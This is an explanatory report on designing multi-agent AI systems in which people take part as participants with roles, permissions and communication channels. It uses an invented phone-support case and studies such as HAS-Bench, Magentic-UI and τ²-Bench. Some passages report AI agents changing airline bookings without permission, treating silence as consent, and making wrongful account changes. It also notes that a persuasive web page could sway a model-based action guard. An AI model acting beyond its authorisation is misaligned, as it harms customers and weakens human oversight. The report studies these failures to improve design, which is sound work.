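# People as agents in multi-agent AI systems: coordination, feedback and accountability

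## What it means to treat a person as an agent

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that work on the same task, each with its own information and its own powers to act. People are usually involved too. They request the work, may have to approve parts of it, and carry out steps that the software can't. For example, a phone company's software can change a customer's contract, but the customer has to restart the phone herself. Designers have often treated these people as customers or overseers outside the system. Researchers now also study systems that include people as members, with their own tasks, permissions and lines of communication.

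### Agents and participants

The word "agent" has no settled meaning in computer science. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and compares definitions from two companies. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that independently gets tasks done on the user's behalf. Anthropic defines it as a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) that directs its own steps and use of tools. A fixed script that renews a subscription every month would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

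Here, an AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses actions and uses tools to pursue a task. A tool is any function the program can call, such as one that looks up a record or clicks a button. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook defines an agent much more broadly, as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from that definition and narrows it to software that contains at least one AI model.

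Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook *Multiagent Systems* describes such a system as several autonomous entities with different information, diverging interests, or both. This definition isn't restricted to software, so a person can be one of the entities. A person also meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent. Calling a person an agent is therefore easy, and the more important question is whether the design states what she can see and do, which programs can turn to her, and for what.

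In this report, "participant" means any member of the system, human or machine, that can observe, communicate or act. A human participant is called a "person" because "human agent" is easily confused with "AI agent". "User" is also ambiguous. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, so one AI agent can be the user of another.

### Ana, Ben and two AI agents

In an invented example, Ana has landed abroad and her phone has no mobile data. She uses the airport's wifi to open her phone company's support chat, where an AI agent answers. This agent is the orchestrator, which plans the work and assigns parts of it to the other participants. It cannot access Ana's account directly, so it instructs a second program, the database agent, to read and change account records. Changes that cost money also need the consent of Ben, a supervisor at the company, so each one stops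 at an approval gate, where an action waits until a person allows it.

The orchestrator asks Ana whether data roaming, the setting that lets a phone use foreign networks for data, is on. She looks at the wrong switch and says it is, but it is off. The orchestrator accepts her answer without checking it, looks for a fix on her account instead, and proposes a €40 roaming pack. Ben approves within eight seconds, the database agent adds the pack, and Ana pays. Her plan already covered data in the country she was visiting, so turning on data roaming would have put her online at no extra charge.

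The case is invented, but researchers use much the same division of powers in tests. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a telecom support exercise in which the AI agent can look up a customer and enable roaming on her line, while only the user can read the phone's status bar or switch off airplane mode. The user is simulated by a language model.

### Three places for a person to stand

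In the simplest arrangement, a person gives the task and leaves. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *HAS-Bench*, a set of tests for mixed groups of people and AI agents, that most tests of AI agents still treat the user this way, as a fixed source of instructions. Ana would type that her data does not work, put the phone away and come back for the result. This makes sense when the instruction contains everything the work requires, but Ana's does not. A capable AI agent that found nothing wrong with her account might well guess that the roaming switch was the problem, but it could neither confirm the guess nor flip the switch.

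Ben supervises from outside the conversation. Software for building AI agents commonly supports this through interrupts, approval gates and review checkpoints. Wu and colleagues object that such mechanisms bring people in late, to judge work the AI agents have already done. The objection fits the invented case, where Ben receives a finished diagnosis with a price and can only approve or reject it. But a supervisor who has not followed the conversation has had less chance to absorb its mistakes, and one supervisor can serve many conversations. Whether Ben's distance helps depends on whether he has anything to check the diagnosis against.

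A person who takes part from inside can supply missing information, correct work in progress, and stop or perform actions while the task is still running. Wu and colleagues represent this as a graph in which each point is a person or an AI agent, with its own responsibilities, tools and limits on what it can see. The lines between points determine who may talk to, delegate to, supervise or interrupt whom. Ana would appear as the only participant who can inspect the phone, so a request to look at the switch again would clearly go to her. Ben could also be inside, with a line to Ana.

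In an airline booking example from the same work, the task was to move a passenger to the cheapest economy flights. Working alone, the AI agent kept the passenger in business class and changed the booking without permission. When it worked as the person's equal partner, it asked about the cabin, booked economy and had authorisation before making the change.

Wu and colleagues ran 397 tasks in six fields with five language models, and equal partnership raised the average success rate by 8.4 percentage points over AI agents working alone. The effect varied by model. In telecom, the field nearest to Ana's trouble, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 2% to 9% while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 11% to 6%, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing overall. All five models are old, and GPT-4.1 also simulated the people, so the results are weak evidence about real customers. Still, they fit the modest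 conclusion that giving a person a place in the design helps only when the AI agent can use what the person gives it.

Feng and colleagues divide the range more finely, into five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Ben is an approver. Their main point is that the developer chooses the user's role, and the AI agent's capability does not determine it. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step.

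### Why a person is not one more component

It would be a mistake to program against Ana and Ben as if they were two more pieces of software, although the common format makes this easy once they have their points on the graph.

The database agent can reread the company's records at any time, but none of them show what is on Ana's screen. The orchestrator gets only her description of the phone, and descriptions can be wrong, as hers was. There is also a lot to describe. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres and colleagues gave the user 30 functions for reading and changing the phone, and gave the AI agent on the company's side 13. Wu and colleagues thought this private knowledge so basic to customer service that they left customer service out when they compared degrees of human involvement step by step, because an AI agent without access to the customer never had the whole problem.

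Ben's difficulty is attention. In eight seconds he can read a name, a product and a price, but he can hardly reconstruct a diagnosis. The orchestrator receives only his approval, with no sign of what he looked at. People in teams know they can't assume a colleague has noticed something, so they check. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander telephoned one of his staff to make sure the man had seen it, because the display could not show whether he had.

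People also decide how much effort to spend. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), sorts people into "lazy" users, who give little more than a verdict or a rating, and "informative" users, who explain, demonstrate or take over part of the work. Ben was lazy in this sense on this request, though the word is unfair to people with a full queue. Ana's effort may vary as well. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they had to take over from an AI agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions at all because they could not tell how far it would go.

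People also reply late, or never. A database call normally returns a result or an error within moments. Ana might answer in ten seconds or only after she gets through passport control, and the orchestrator can't distinguish a customer who is still looking through her settings from one who has given up. Zou and colleagues therefore distinguish designs for real-time exchange from designs that let work continue during a delay.

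People also differ in what they want. Ana wants her maps back soon and cheaply. Ben presumably wants both to make good decisions and to get through his requests, and spending a few more seconds on this one would have served only the first aim. Their interests diverge, in Shoham and Leyton-Brown's sense, even though everyone is cooperating. Klein and colleagues write that people can coordinate around a common goal, like a relay team, or around separate goals, like drivers on a highway who each want to arrive safely, and Ana and Ben are closer to the drivers.

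The last difference is legal. Ana has a contract with the company, owes the amount billed, and can dispute it. Ben is an employee, and his approval is part of his job. Neither AI agent can own money or be sued, so a person or an organisation has to bear any loss the agents cause, though who should bear the €40 is a separate question.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers were concerned with how people work with semi-independent machines long before language models existed. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine and monitors it while the machine handles the moment-to-moment work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's scales of machine autonomy to a ten-level scale from this tradition, which Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it into a model of types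 as well as levels of automation. Researchers in this tradition have long paid attention to the supervisor's limits. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan put information overload first in their list of ten problems of supervisory control for networked military forces.

In supervisory control, a person is in charge and a machine carries out orders. Mixed-initiative interaction loosened that arrangement by letting either side make the next move. In the late 1990s, some researchers wanted software that acted on the user's behalf, while others wanted better tools for users to control directly. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed combining the two. His test system, LookOut, scanned an email that the user had opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate and the benefits and drawbacks of acting, it did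 nothing, asked her, or filled in the appointment.

LookOut already dealt with two of the traits that set Ana and Ben apart from software. Horvitz treated an interruption as a burden on the person, so a question had to be useful enough to justify it. He also allowed for the person not answering. LookOut based the length of its wait on the estimated probability that the user wanted its help, and withdrew if no answer came.

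Five years later, Klein and colleagues took human teamwork as the model. They argued that people who act together enter a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work together and prevent breakdowns in coordination. Participants must be able to predict and redirect one another. They must also maintain common ground, which is what they know, and know that the others know, about the task and each other's actions. They expect whoever detects a faulty shared belief to repair it. Ana and the orchestrator had a faulty shared belief about a switch, and neither detected it.

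Klein and colleagues wrote that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter into such an agreement as people do. They imagined that future programs might at best join a team the way a novice or a young child can. Language models hold a conversation far better than anything available in 2004, so part of this doubt is out of date, but the demand behind it still applies. An orchestrator can be fluent and courteous and still base a €40 purchase on one unchecked answer.

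In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues count supervisory control and mixed-initiative interaction among many attempts to make machines less like tools and more like teammates. Nearly all of that effort went into designing the machine. Wu and colleagues shift some of it to the person's side of the design, which is where the invented case has the most unresolved questions.

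Should Ben have been able to write to Ana, and what should have happened to her request if he had been at lunch? When should the orchestrator have stopped relying on Ana's account and asked her to look again? How can an AI agent help repair a phone that it cannot see and that its owner may be changing as they talk? If Ana complains the next day, could her complaint improve the advice to the next customer, or make it worse? What information would Ben have needed, and how much time to review it, for his approval to count as a check? Would a test with a language model in Ana's place have exposed the weakness in advance? Which of the four participants went wrong, and what records would someone need to find out? Who should bear the €40 loss?

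## Giving the person a role, permissions and a way to be reached

In the invented case, Ben could not have asked Ana a question because the company's software gave him no way to reach her. Similarly, an AI agent can turn to a person only if the developers have specified that she is there, what she can see and do, and how messages reach her. They can specify this in a paragraph of text or in a detailed map of who may ask whom for what, and their choice affects what the person can later do about a mistake.

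### People and programs in one graph

HAS-Framework, the software on which Wu and colleagues built the HAS-Bench tests, takes the detailed approach. In its graph, Ana and Ben would be points alongside the programs. A person's entry has the same fields as a program's. Each line between points has a direction and a type, such as "supervises" or "handoff". A "supervises" line from Ben to the orchestrator gives him authority over it, but not the reverse.

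What each participant can see has an exact definition. At step $t$, participant $i$ receives the observation

$$o_i^t = \mathcal{O}_i(s_t, h_t, \mathcal{G}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the shared environment, $h_t$ is the history of the interaction so far and $\mathcal{G}$ is the graph. Each participant has a separate function $\mathcal{O}_i$, so two people can observe quite different things at the same moment. In the invented case, Ana's function returns her phone's screen and the chat, while Ben's returns a diagnosis, a product and a price.

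A person can appear in such a graph and still have nothing to do. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues had language models check whether the person in each test scenario could supply information, a decision or an action that changed how the task went, and whether a simpler arrangement of the participants would produce the same behaviour. Developers could check a real design in the same way. If every run would come out the same without Ben, he has no role in the system, even if the software gives him a job title.

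### Clarification, feedback and control

HAS-Framework sorts everything that passes between a person and an AI agent into three channels. Clarification supplies missing information or resolves ambiguity before the AI agent commits to a plan or action. Feedback evaluates or corrects something that already exists, such as a draft or a diagnosis. Control determines whether an action happens, how, and who performs it.

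A message's channel depends on its effect, whatever its wording. Wu and colleagues check for control first, then feedback, then clarification. "Do not send that message" is control if the message is waiting to go out, whereas a complaint that the draft is too informal is feedback. In the invented case, asking Ana whether data roaming is on is clarification. Asking her to switch it on is control, because the orchestrator can't do that itself.

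Software that treats all of this as "human input" can easily mistake one kind of yes for another, for example by taking Ana's "yes, it's on" as consent to a €40 charge. In a HAS-Bench comparison with GPT-4.1 and simulated people, the AI agent avoided unauthorised protected actions in every task when it had only the control channel, compared with 51% of tasks when it had only clarification and 54% when it had only feedback.

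An AI agent uses a channel by calling a function, much as it uses a tool. The framework then pauses the agent, checks that the settings permit the request and that the agent has interactions left in its allowance, and sends the request to a person by a suitable route. The person replies in a fixed format. For a control request, they can approve, refuse, stop, override or take over the action. The framework adds the reply to the agent's memory and to the trace, which records the sequence of events in the run, and the agent resumes.

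In principle, either side can open any of the channels. A person may volunteer a fact, criticise a plan that nobody asked her to review, or veto an action. In the default setting of HAS-Bench, however, the simulated people only answered requests. Wu and colleagues compared this with a setting in which a person spoke up unasked, but she gave prepared information at a fixed turn. The comparison did not include the harder case of a customer who interrupts at a moment of her own choosing.

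### The invented case as a graph

Ana's case, which is invented, has four points.

| Participant | Responsible for | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Describing the fault, operating the phone | Her phone and the chat | Phone settings |
| Ben | Allowing or refusing charges | The request sent to him | Nothing directly |
| Orchestrator | Diagnosing, planning, talking to Ana | The chat and the database agent's reports | Nothing directly |
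| Database agent | Reading and changing the account | Account records | The account, with charges only after Ben allows them |

The links are where the design could have been different.

| From | To | What the link allows | Present in the invented case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Ana | Ask about the phone (clarification) | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Ana | Ask her to change a setting (control) | Yes, but unused |
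| Ana | Orchestrator | Correct an answer, dispute the diagnosis, call a halt (all three channels) | Only as ordinary chat |
| Orchestrator | Database agent | Delegate reading and changing records | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Ben | Request approval of a charge (control) | Yes |
| Ben | Orchestrator | Send a diagnosis back for more work (feedback) | No |
| Ben | Ana | Ask a question (clarification) | No |

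Ben could have asked Ana for a screenshot of the switch if he had had a link to her. A feedback link would have let him send the diagnosis back with a note to check what her plan covered. Either step might have saved her €40.

I wouldn't blame everything on the missing links, however. The orchestrator already had a link to the database agent but never asked it to read the terms of Ana's plan, which would have shown that she didn't need the pack. A graph can direct a question to whoever can answer it, but it can't ensure that an AI agent thinks to ask it or that the answer is true.

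### Simpler designs

An interrupt is much easier to build. The workflow runs to a point the developers have marked, saves its state and waits, then resumes with whatever the person enters. This is enough for Ben's approval gate. But an interrupt doesn't specify who should reply, so the developers have to decide that separately, along with what that person needs to know. It also works only at the marked points, so it doesn't help Ana if she realises halfway through that she looked at the wrong switch.

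AutoGen, a 2023 framework for building groups of AI agents that exchange messages, offered another simple design: the user proxy, a stand-in for the person that the other agents can address like any member of the group. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea further. In this open-source research prototype from Microsoft, an orchestrator directs separate agents for browsing the web, writing code and handling files. The person is also a member of this team, and whatever she types enters the conversation as a message from an agent called UserProxy.

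The orchestrator chooses who does the next step by comparing short text descriptions of the members. The UserProxy description lists what the person can do (use the same browser, clarify the task, solve a CAPTCHA) and what she can't (write or run code). It also includes an instruction to try the other agents before asking her for help. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at this wording through informal use, because they had no data on when an interruption is the right choice. A developer can make the system ask more or less often by editing the instruction, but the language model may not follow it.

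In Magentic-UI the person takes part in three main ways. She and the orchestrator first agree on a plan that lists the steps and the agent responsible for each. She can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in writing, and nothing runs until she accepts the plan. During the work she can pause the agents and use their browser herself, and the orchestrator can hand her a step. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, an employee booking a shuttle to work corrects the booking link in the plan, interrupts to pick a different seat, and enters her own payment details when the system prompts her.

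The third way is through action guards, which hold back risky actions until she approves them. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or sometimes irreversible. The system always asks for approval before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling a page. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a second language model judges whether the click needs approval. The "always" and "never" rules are ordinary code, so a persuasive web page cannot override them. The second model's judgement lacks that protection, which matters because most actions in a browser are clicks.

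In tests in April and May 2025, Mozannar and colleagues removed UserProxy from Magentic-UI's team and approved every plan and action automatically. On GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of questions that require web research, Magentic-UI matched Magentic-One, the autonomous system they had adapted. Magentic-One scored 38% on GAIA, where the best system listed at the time scored 80%. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, Magentic-UI reached 72.2% with the model GPT-4o. Designing the system to include a person therefore did not weaken it when it worked alone. They studied separately whether a person improves the results, using simulated users and qualitative sessions with real ones.

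Magentic-UI lets the person shape the plan before work starts and take over at any time, which is more than the simulated people could do in HAS-Bench's default setting. Wu and colleagues' complaint that existing software brings people in late therefore seems too harsh on it. But Magentic-UI assumes that one person requests the work, supplies the information and approves the actions, so it would include Ana but not Ben.

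### Whom to ask, what to show, and what to do about silence

When a system includes several people, its developers need rules about whose answer counts. Ana makes the final decisions about her phone and what she will buy, and Ben makes the final decision about what the company will sell her without further checks. If either refuses, the purchase should stop. Typed links help because they attach each kind of authority to a particular person, so questions about the switch go to Ana and questions about price list exceptions go to Ben.

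The route a message takes also matters. Zou and colleagues distinguish centralised, decentralised and hierarchical message passing, as well as shared message pools that several participants can read. The invented case is centralised, since every message goes through the orchestrator. This is convenient for Ana, who has one conversation to follow, but Ben learns only what the orchestrator passes on about her phone. If the orchestrator accepts a wrong answer, its summary will present that answer as fact. Giving Ben access to the chat would fix this, but he would have more to read for every request.

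Ana is in a live conversation, while Ben works through a queue, so the software must be able to pause and resume without losing its place. Magentic-UI periodically saves the team's state for this reason. It also lets one person run several tasks at once and marks each one that needs their attention. Mozannar and colleagues expect the limit to be how many agents a person can oversee. The situation may also change during a delay, which developers can easily overlook. If Ana finds the right switch while the request is waiting for Ben, the problem will already be solved by the time he approves the request.

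Ben also needs to know where the diagnosis came from. Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, recommend providing data sources, uncertainty indicators and feedback channels. For Ben, that could be as simple as changing "roaming is on" to "the customer reports that roaming is on; not checked". But more explanation isn't always better. One expert they consulted said, "You don't want to [get] an explanation for every click".

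This advice belongs to a set of 24 guidelines presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. They cover a team from its formation to its last task, and each is for one or more of four parties: the AI agent, the person working with it, the designer of the team and the organisation around it. Developers can put the guidelines for the AI agent into its instructions or train it to follow them. Some guidelines depend on others. For instance, a person can use prompts to check an AI agent's output only if the organisation has taught her how.

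Yurrita and colleagues wrote 27 guidelines based on a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 empirical papers, then cut them to 24 after a study with 10 more experts. The experts assessed whether the guidelines were relevant, clear and useful for generating ideas. Their opinion is useful, but it doesn't show that teams following the guidelines perform better. The guidelines are also written for workplaces, so they suit Ben, whom the company can train, better than Ana, who arrives with a broken connection and no training.

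Eventually someone won't answer a request. HAS-Framework lets requests expire, but the developers still have to decide what the AI agent does next. If Ben doesn't answer, the purchase should not go through. The request can move to another supervisor, and the orchestrator can tell Ana that she is waiting for a decision. If Ana doesn't answer, nobody has checked the switch, so the orchestrator should not assume the likelier answer.

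Systems should avoid implicit approval, a setting that treats silence as consent. Wu and colleagues had it switched on in the fully automatic run of their airline example, and as a result the AI agent changed a passenger's booking without permission.

### How many AI agents should stand behind the one Ana talks to?

Yurrita and colleagues advise designers to make AI agents modular, so that a team can be rearranged. For Ana's phone company, that might mean one program for talking to customers, another for account records and a third for company policy. A possible advantage is that each program would have a narrow job and could catch the others' mistakes. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared almost exactly this arrangement with a single AI agent that did everything.

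Yang and Shi used the airline, retail and telecom exercises from *τ²-Bench*, with a language model playing the customer. In the multi-agent version, only the orchestrator talked to the customer, only a database agent could use tools, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. All three ran on the same model as the single agent they were compared with. The study covered six models, none of them its maker's largest, and about 7,950 simulated conversations. Yang and Shi also capped the text that the multi-agent version could generate at four times what the single agent used in a fairly long conversation.

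They wanted, in part, to test a rule that Kim and colleagues had derived from tasks without a user. Under this rule, extra agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and hurt when it succeeds more often.

The multi-agent version scored an average of 28 percentage points lower than the single agent across 12 pairings of a model with a field, with a 95% interval of 12 to 44 points. Of the 13 pairings that passed the basic technical checks, the multi-agent version did worse in 12 and tied in one. In two pairings the single agent was clearly weak enough for the rule to predict a gain, but the multi-agent version scored 13 and 22 points lower. Its only clear gain, of 10 points, came when Yang and Shi reran the tied pairing with a different model as the customer.

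About three quarters of the average loss came from the 666 of 1,950 multi-agent conversations that hit the cap. A turn that used a tool took at least two calls to the model in a multi-agent conversation, where the single agent needed one. The cap did not explain all of the loss, though. When Yang and Shi removed it for three pairings, the multi-agent version caught up with the single agent in only one, and there it generated 5.5 times as much text.

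The extra agents didn't prevent many wrongful changes to the records either. The single agent made them in 55 failed conversations and the multi-agent version in 43, a difference that could easily be chance. But failures to make any change when one was needed rose from 126 to 268.

The comparison has a serious flaw, which Yang and Shi report themselves. Only the database agent had the tool descriptions, and some of the orchestrator's orders named tools that did not exist. Of the orders to change a record, the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written, when the study's plan had required 90%. In a small trial, Yang and Shi gave the orchestrator the descriptions and the figure rose to 72% (13 of 18 orders), but they did not repeat the main experiment with this fix.

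They also tested a single agent that planned and reviewed its own steps under the same cap. In three pairings it performed about as well as the ordinary single agent, and in two of those it beat the multi-agent version, by 24 and 8 points. The extra planning therefore probably didn't cause the multi-agent version's lower scores. But this agent could see the tool descriptions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of planning without those descriptions.

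I read this as good evidence against an orchestrator with poor information about its tools, but much weaker evidence against multi-agent customer support in general, because Yang and Shi tested only one architecture. A version whose orchestrator has better information about the tools might do considerably better. Still, their results give Ana's phone company no reason to expect better service from several AI agents than from one. The company would do well to start with one agent and add a second only if the pair does better in a test on a comparable budget.

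The company might also want a separate database agent to keep account access away from the program that reads whatever customers type. Ordinary code that checks every change before it reaches the account offers much of the same protection without a second language model. Ben's approval gate belongs in that code too, so that no AI agent can add a charge without him.

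## Deciding when the AI acts, asks or hands over

An AI agent that can reach a person has to decide when to do so. Every question takes up someone's time and holds up the work, but an agent that never asks will make mistakes a person could have prevented. Designers can weigh interruptions against mistakes by assigning each a numerical penalty.

### The ask-or-act rule

Suppose an AI agent has one decision to make. It has a probability $p$ of being right, and the person it could ask has a probability $q$. An error costs $L$ whoever makes it. Asking costs $c$, which covers the person's time and any delay. If the agent acts alone, it can expect to lose $(1-p)L$. If it asks and follows the answer, it can expect to lose $c + (1-q)L$. Asking is cheaper when

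$$c + (1-q)L < (1-p)L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q - p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

Asking a person is worthwhile only if the person's accuracy exceeds the agent's by more than the loss from asking divided by the loss from an error.

To apply this to the invented case, suppose the phone company removes the approval gate and lets the orchestrator decide when to consult Ben about a €40 roaming pack. A wrong decision costs €40, and a question costs €2 in Ben's time and Ana's waiting. Ben is right 95% of the time if he can look into the request properly. Since €2 is 5% of €40, the orchestrator should ask when its own chance of being right is more than 5 percentage points below Ben's, which means below 90%. At 85%, acting alone costs 0.15 × €40 = €6 on average, while asking costs €2 + 0.05 × €40 = €4. At 93%, acting alone costs only €2.80, so the orchestrator should act without asking.

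The result depends heavily on whether a mistake can be undone. If the company could spot a needless pack and refund it for €5 of staff time, $c/L$ would rise to 0.4 and the orchestrator should ask only below 55%. The two kinds of error may also do different amounts of harm, since refusing a pack to someone who needs it leaves her offline. The designer then has to price each error separately, but the comparison works the same way.

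*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reviewed the rules that engineers were using for this decision. One of them, from Horvitz and two colleagues, compares expected values as above. Under others, the software hands the decision to a person whenever it is very uncertain, or whenever a mistake could do serious harm. These rules are simpler, but they ignore how much the person knows. An uncertain agent gains nothing by asking someone who is just as uncertain, and handing over a dangerous decision doesn't make it safer if the person knows less than the agent.

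### Where the numbers mislead

The rule needs a realistic value for $p$. An AI agent is calibrated if it is right in about 90% of the cases where it estimates a 90% chance, and many errors in using the rule come from poorly calibrated agents. In Ana's case, the orchestrator's diagnosis might have been 95% likely to be right if roaming was on. But suppose one customer in five misreports whether roaming is on, and that a pack bought after such a mistake is always useless. The chance of being right is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. An orchestrator that uses 95% will act, expecting to lose €2 on average, but its actual average loss will be €9.60. Underconfidence also wastes money, though less in this case. An agent that is right 95% of the time but estimates 85% will pay €4 to ask when acting would have cost €2 on average.

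A second opinion is also worth little if both sides make the same mistakes. The difference in accuracy can be written as

$$q - p = P(\text{person right, AI wrong}) - P(\text{AI right, person wrong}),$$

so the question has to reach someone who is often right when the AI is wrong. Ben knows about Ana's switch only from the orchestrator's summary. His 95% is an average over all requests, including many easy ones. On requests where the customer has described her phone, suppose he accepts the same false reports as the orchestrator and is right only 85% of the time. Asking him then costs €8, made up of €2 for the question and €6 for the errors that remain. The orchestrator would do better to ask Ana for a screenshot, because it would give new information about the phone.

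Ben's accuracy may also depend on how many questions he gets. If it falls to 88% on a busy day, asking him at $p = 0.85$ costs €6.80, which is more than acting alone. Each extra question can also make his other answers slightly less accurate. If he handles 100 requests a day and one more lowers his accuracy on each by 0.05 percentage points, the additional errors cost 100 × 0.0005 × €40 = €2. The question then costs €4 instead of €2, so the orchestrator should ask only when $p$ is below 0.85. An agent that evaluates each question separately will miss this cost and ask too often.

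### Learning to defer

A single $p$ and a single $q$ also hide the fact that people and AI agents are good at different things. Learning to defer replaces them with estimates for each case. With the costs used above, the AI should pass case $x$ to the person when

$$q(x) - p(x) > \frac{c}{L}.$$

The designer trains a model on past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's answer, so that it learns where it and the person each tend to go wrong. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work to a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel.

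The following invented figures show why this can help even when the person is less accurate overall.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Orchestrator right | Ben right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to the price list | 25% | 70% | 95% |
| Everything else | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| All requests | 100% | 85% | 80% |

If the orchestrator sends Ben only the exceptions, the pair is right 91.25% of the time, more often than either would be alone. The bottom row by itself would wrongly suggest never asking him. At the earlier prices, errors cost €3.50 per request and questions add €0.50, for a total of €4. The orchestrator alone would cost €6, and sending everything to Ben would cost €10.

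The difference between 91.25% and 85% is a team gain, the amount by which people and AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. It depends entirely on sending each request to the right participant.

To find the pattern in the table, the company needs to know how Ben would have answered requests that he never saw. It could send him a random sample of the orchestrator's ordinary work, at €2 per item, and repeat this when the price list changes or someone else takes over his job. Li and colleagues point out that these methods are also limited because they usually decide who should make one prediction. In a longer task, the decision comes up repeatedly, and the value of involving the person changes along the way. For example, asking Ana about the switch again is pointless once she has sent a screenshot.

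### Planning for a person who does not reply

The calculations so far assume that the person answers. Scerri and colleagues criticised existing methods because the agent chooses only once, either to act or to hand over the decision and wait. An agent that hands over a decision by email may receive no confirmation that anyone has read the message. In a group, everyone who depends on the decision also has to wait.

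Their alternative is a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that the agent follows until someone makes the decision. In their notation, A means the agent tries to decide, H means it gives the decision to a person, and D means it changes the arrangements with the rest of the team to gain time. Under the strategy ADAH, the agent tries to decide, tells the others to expect a delay if it can't, tries again, and finally gives the decision to a person. The agent chooses the sequence in advance because the value of asking now depends on what it will do if nobody replies.

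The chance of a reply can be added to the ask-or-act rule. Let the person reply in time with probability $r$. If she doesn't, the agent makes the decision itself, and the lost time costs an additional $d$. The expected cost of asking first is

$$c + r(1-q)L + (1-r)\big[(1-p)L + d\big].$$

With $p = 0.85$, $d = €1$ and the other figures as before, asking costs €5 if 80% of questions get a reply and €6.50 if only half do. Acting immediately costs €6, so asking is cheaper only if the chance of a reply is above 60%. An agent told that Ben was at lunch would therefore decide differently from one given only his accuracy.

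In the original version of the invented case, the AI can't fall back on acting alone, because a charge needs Ben's consent. If he doesn't reply, the plan already suggested is HDH in this notation, and the AI buys nothing if the second supervisor doesn't answer either.

Scerri and colleagues used their approach in Electric Elves, a system that assisted a research group at the University of Southern California for more than six months. Each user had a software agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user to give a talk. Its hardest regular task was judging whether the user would arrive at a meeting on time. Asking too often would annoy the user, but waiting for an answer could leave the other attendees unsure whether to start.

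An earlier version with one-shot handovers had failed badly. The new version chose its strategies with a Markov decision process. This model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability and value of each outcome, so that software can plan several steps ahead. The system made many thousands of decisions and often transferred control several times when a user did not respond. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions consistently sensible, but they were assessing their own system, and at least one of them was also a user.

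In separate experiments, the agents made more decisions alone as the penalty for handing them over rose. They also acted alone more when the penalty for changing the team's arrangements was either very low or very high, and less when it was in between. A designer who raises one penalty in such a model therefore can't assume that the agent's behaviour will keep shifting in the same direction.

Users also wanted more control over the strategies, so Scerri and colleagues added constraints that could forbid or require particular actions. Ben's authority over charges is one such constraint, and it applies however high the orchestrator's estimate of $p$ is.

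*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using these strategies to govern when today's AI agents act, ask for information, seek permission or return control. The models behind these strategies would have to include uncertain results from tools, whether an action can be reversed, what each participant may do, and whether a person is available. The phone company already has much of this information in its staff schedules and refund policies, but the orchestrator would need access to it.

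### Choosing how much the person directs

Designers can also make part of this decision before the task starts by choosing an agency level. HAS-Bench uses a five-level scale that Shao and colleagues proposed in 2025.

| Level | Name | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Full automation | Takes no part while the AI agent works |
| A2 | Minimal input | Answers or approves at a few key points |
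| A3 | Equal partnership | Works back and forth with the agent |
| A4 | Agent-assisted | Leads the work, with substantial help from the agent |
| A5 | Human-driven | Directs the task throughout |

Wu and colleagues tested A1, A3 and A4. In A3, their default, the simulated people wait to be asked, so this setting tests both whether a model asks at the right times and whether the answers help.

Models gained an average of 8.4 percentage points from A1 to A3, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points and, working with a simulated person, completed 28% of the tasks it had failed alone. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, lost 0.2 points and completed 0.5% of the tasks it had failed alone.

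On research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 usually delivered a finished proposal without consulting the person much, and none of its proposals passed. It probably needed to ask more. Llama-3.1-8B had a different problem on coding tasks. People took 41% of the steps in its runs, but it delivered usable output in only 36% of them. It had plenty of human input but could not use it, so the ask-or-act rule's assumption that the agent can follow a correct answer did not hold.

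Moving from A1 to A3 also raised safety by an average of 26.9 points on 35 tasks that needed authorisation. A run counted as safe if the agent took no protected action without prior approval. The gain partly reflects the test's design, because nobody could approve anything at A1, so the agent could be safe only by avoiding protected actions. The result shows that models often asked for permission when they could, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would have recognised the danger by themselves.

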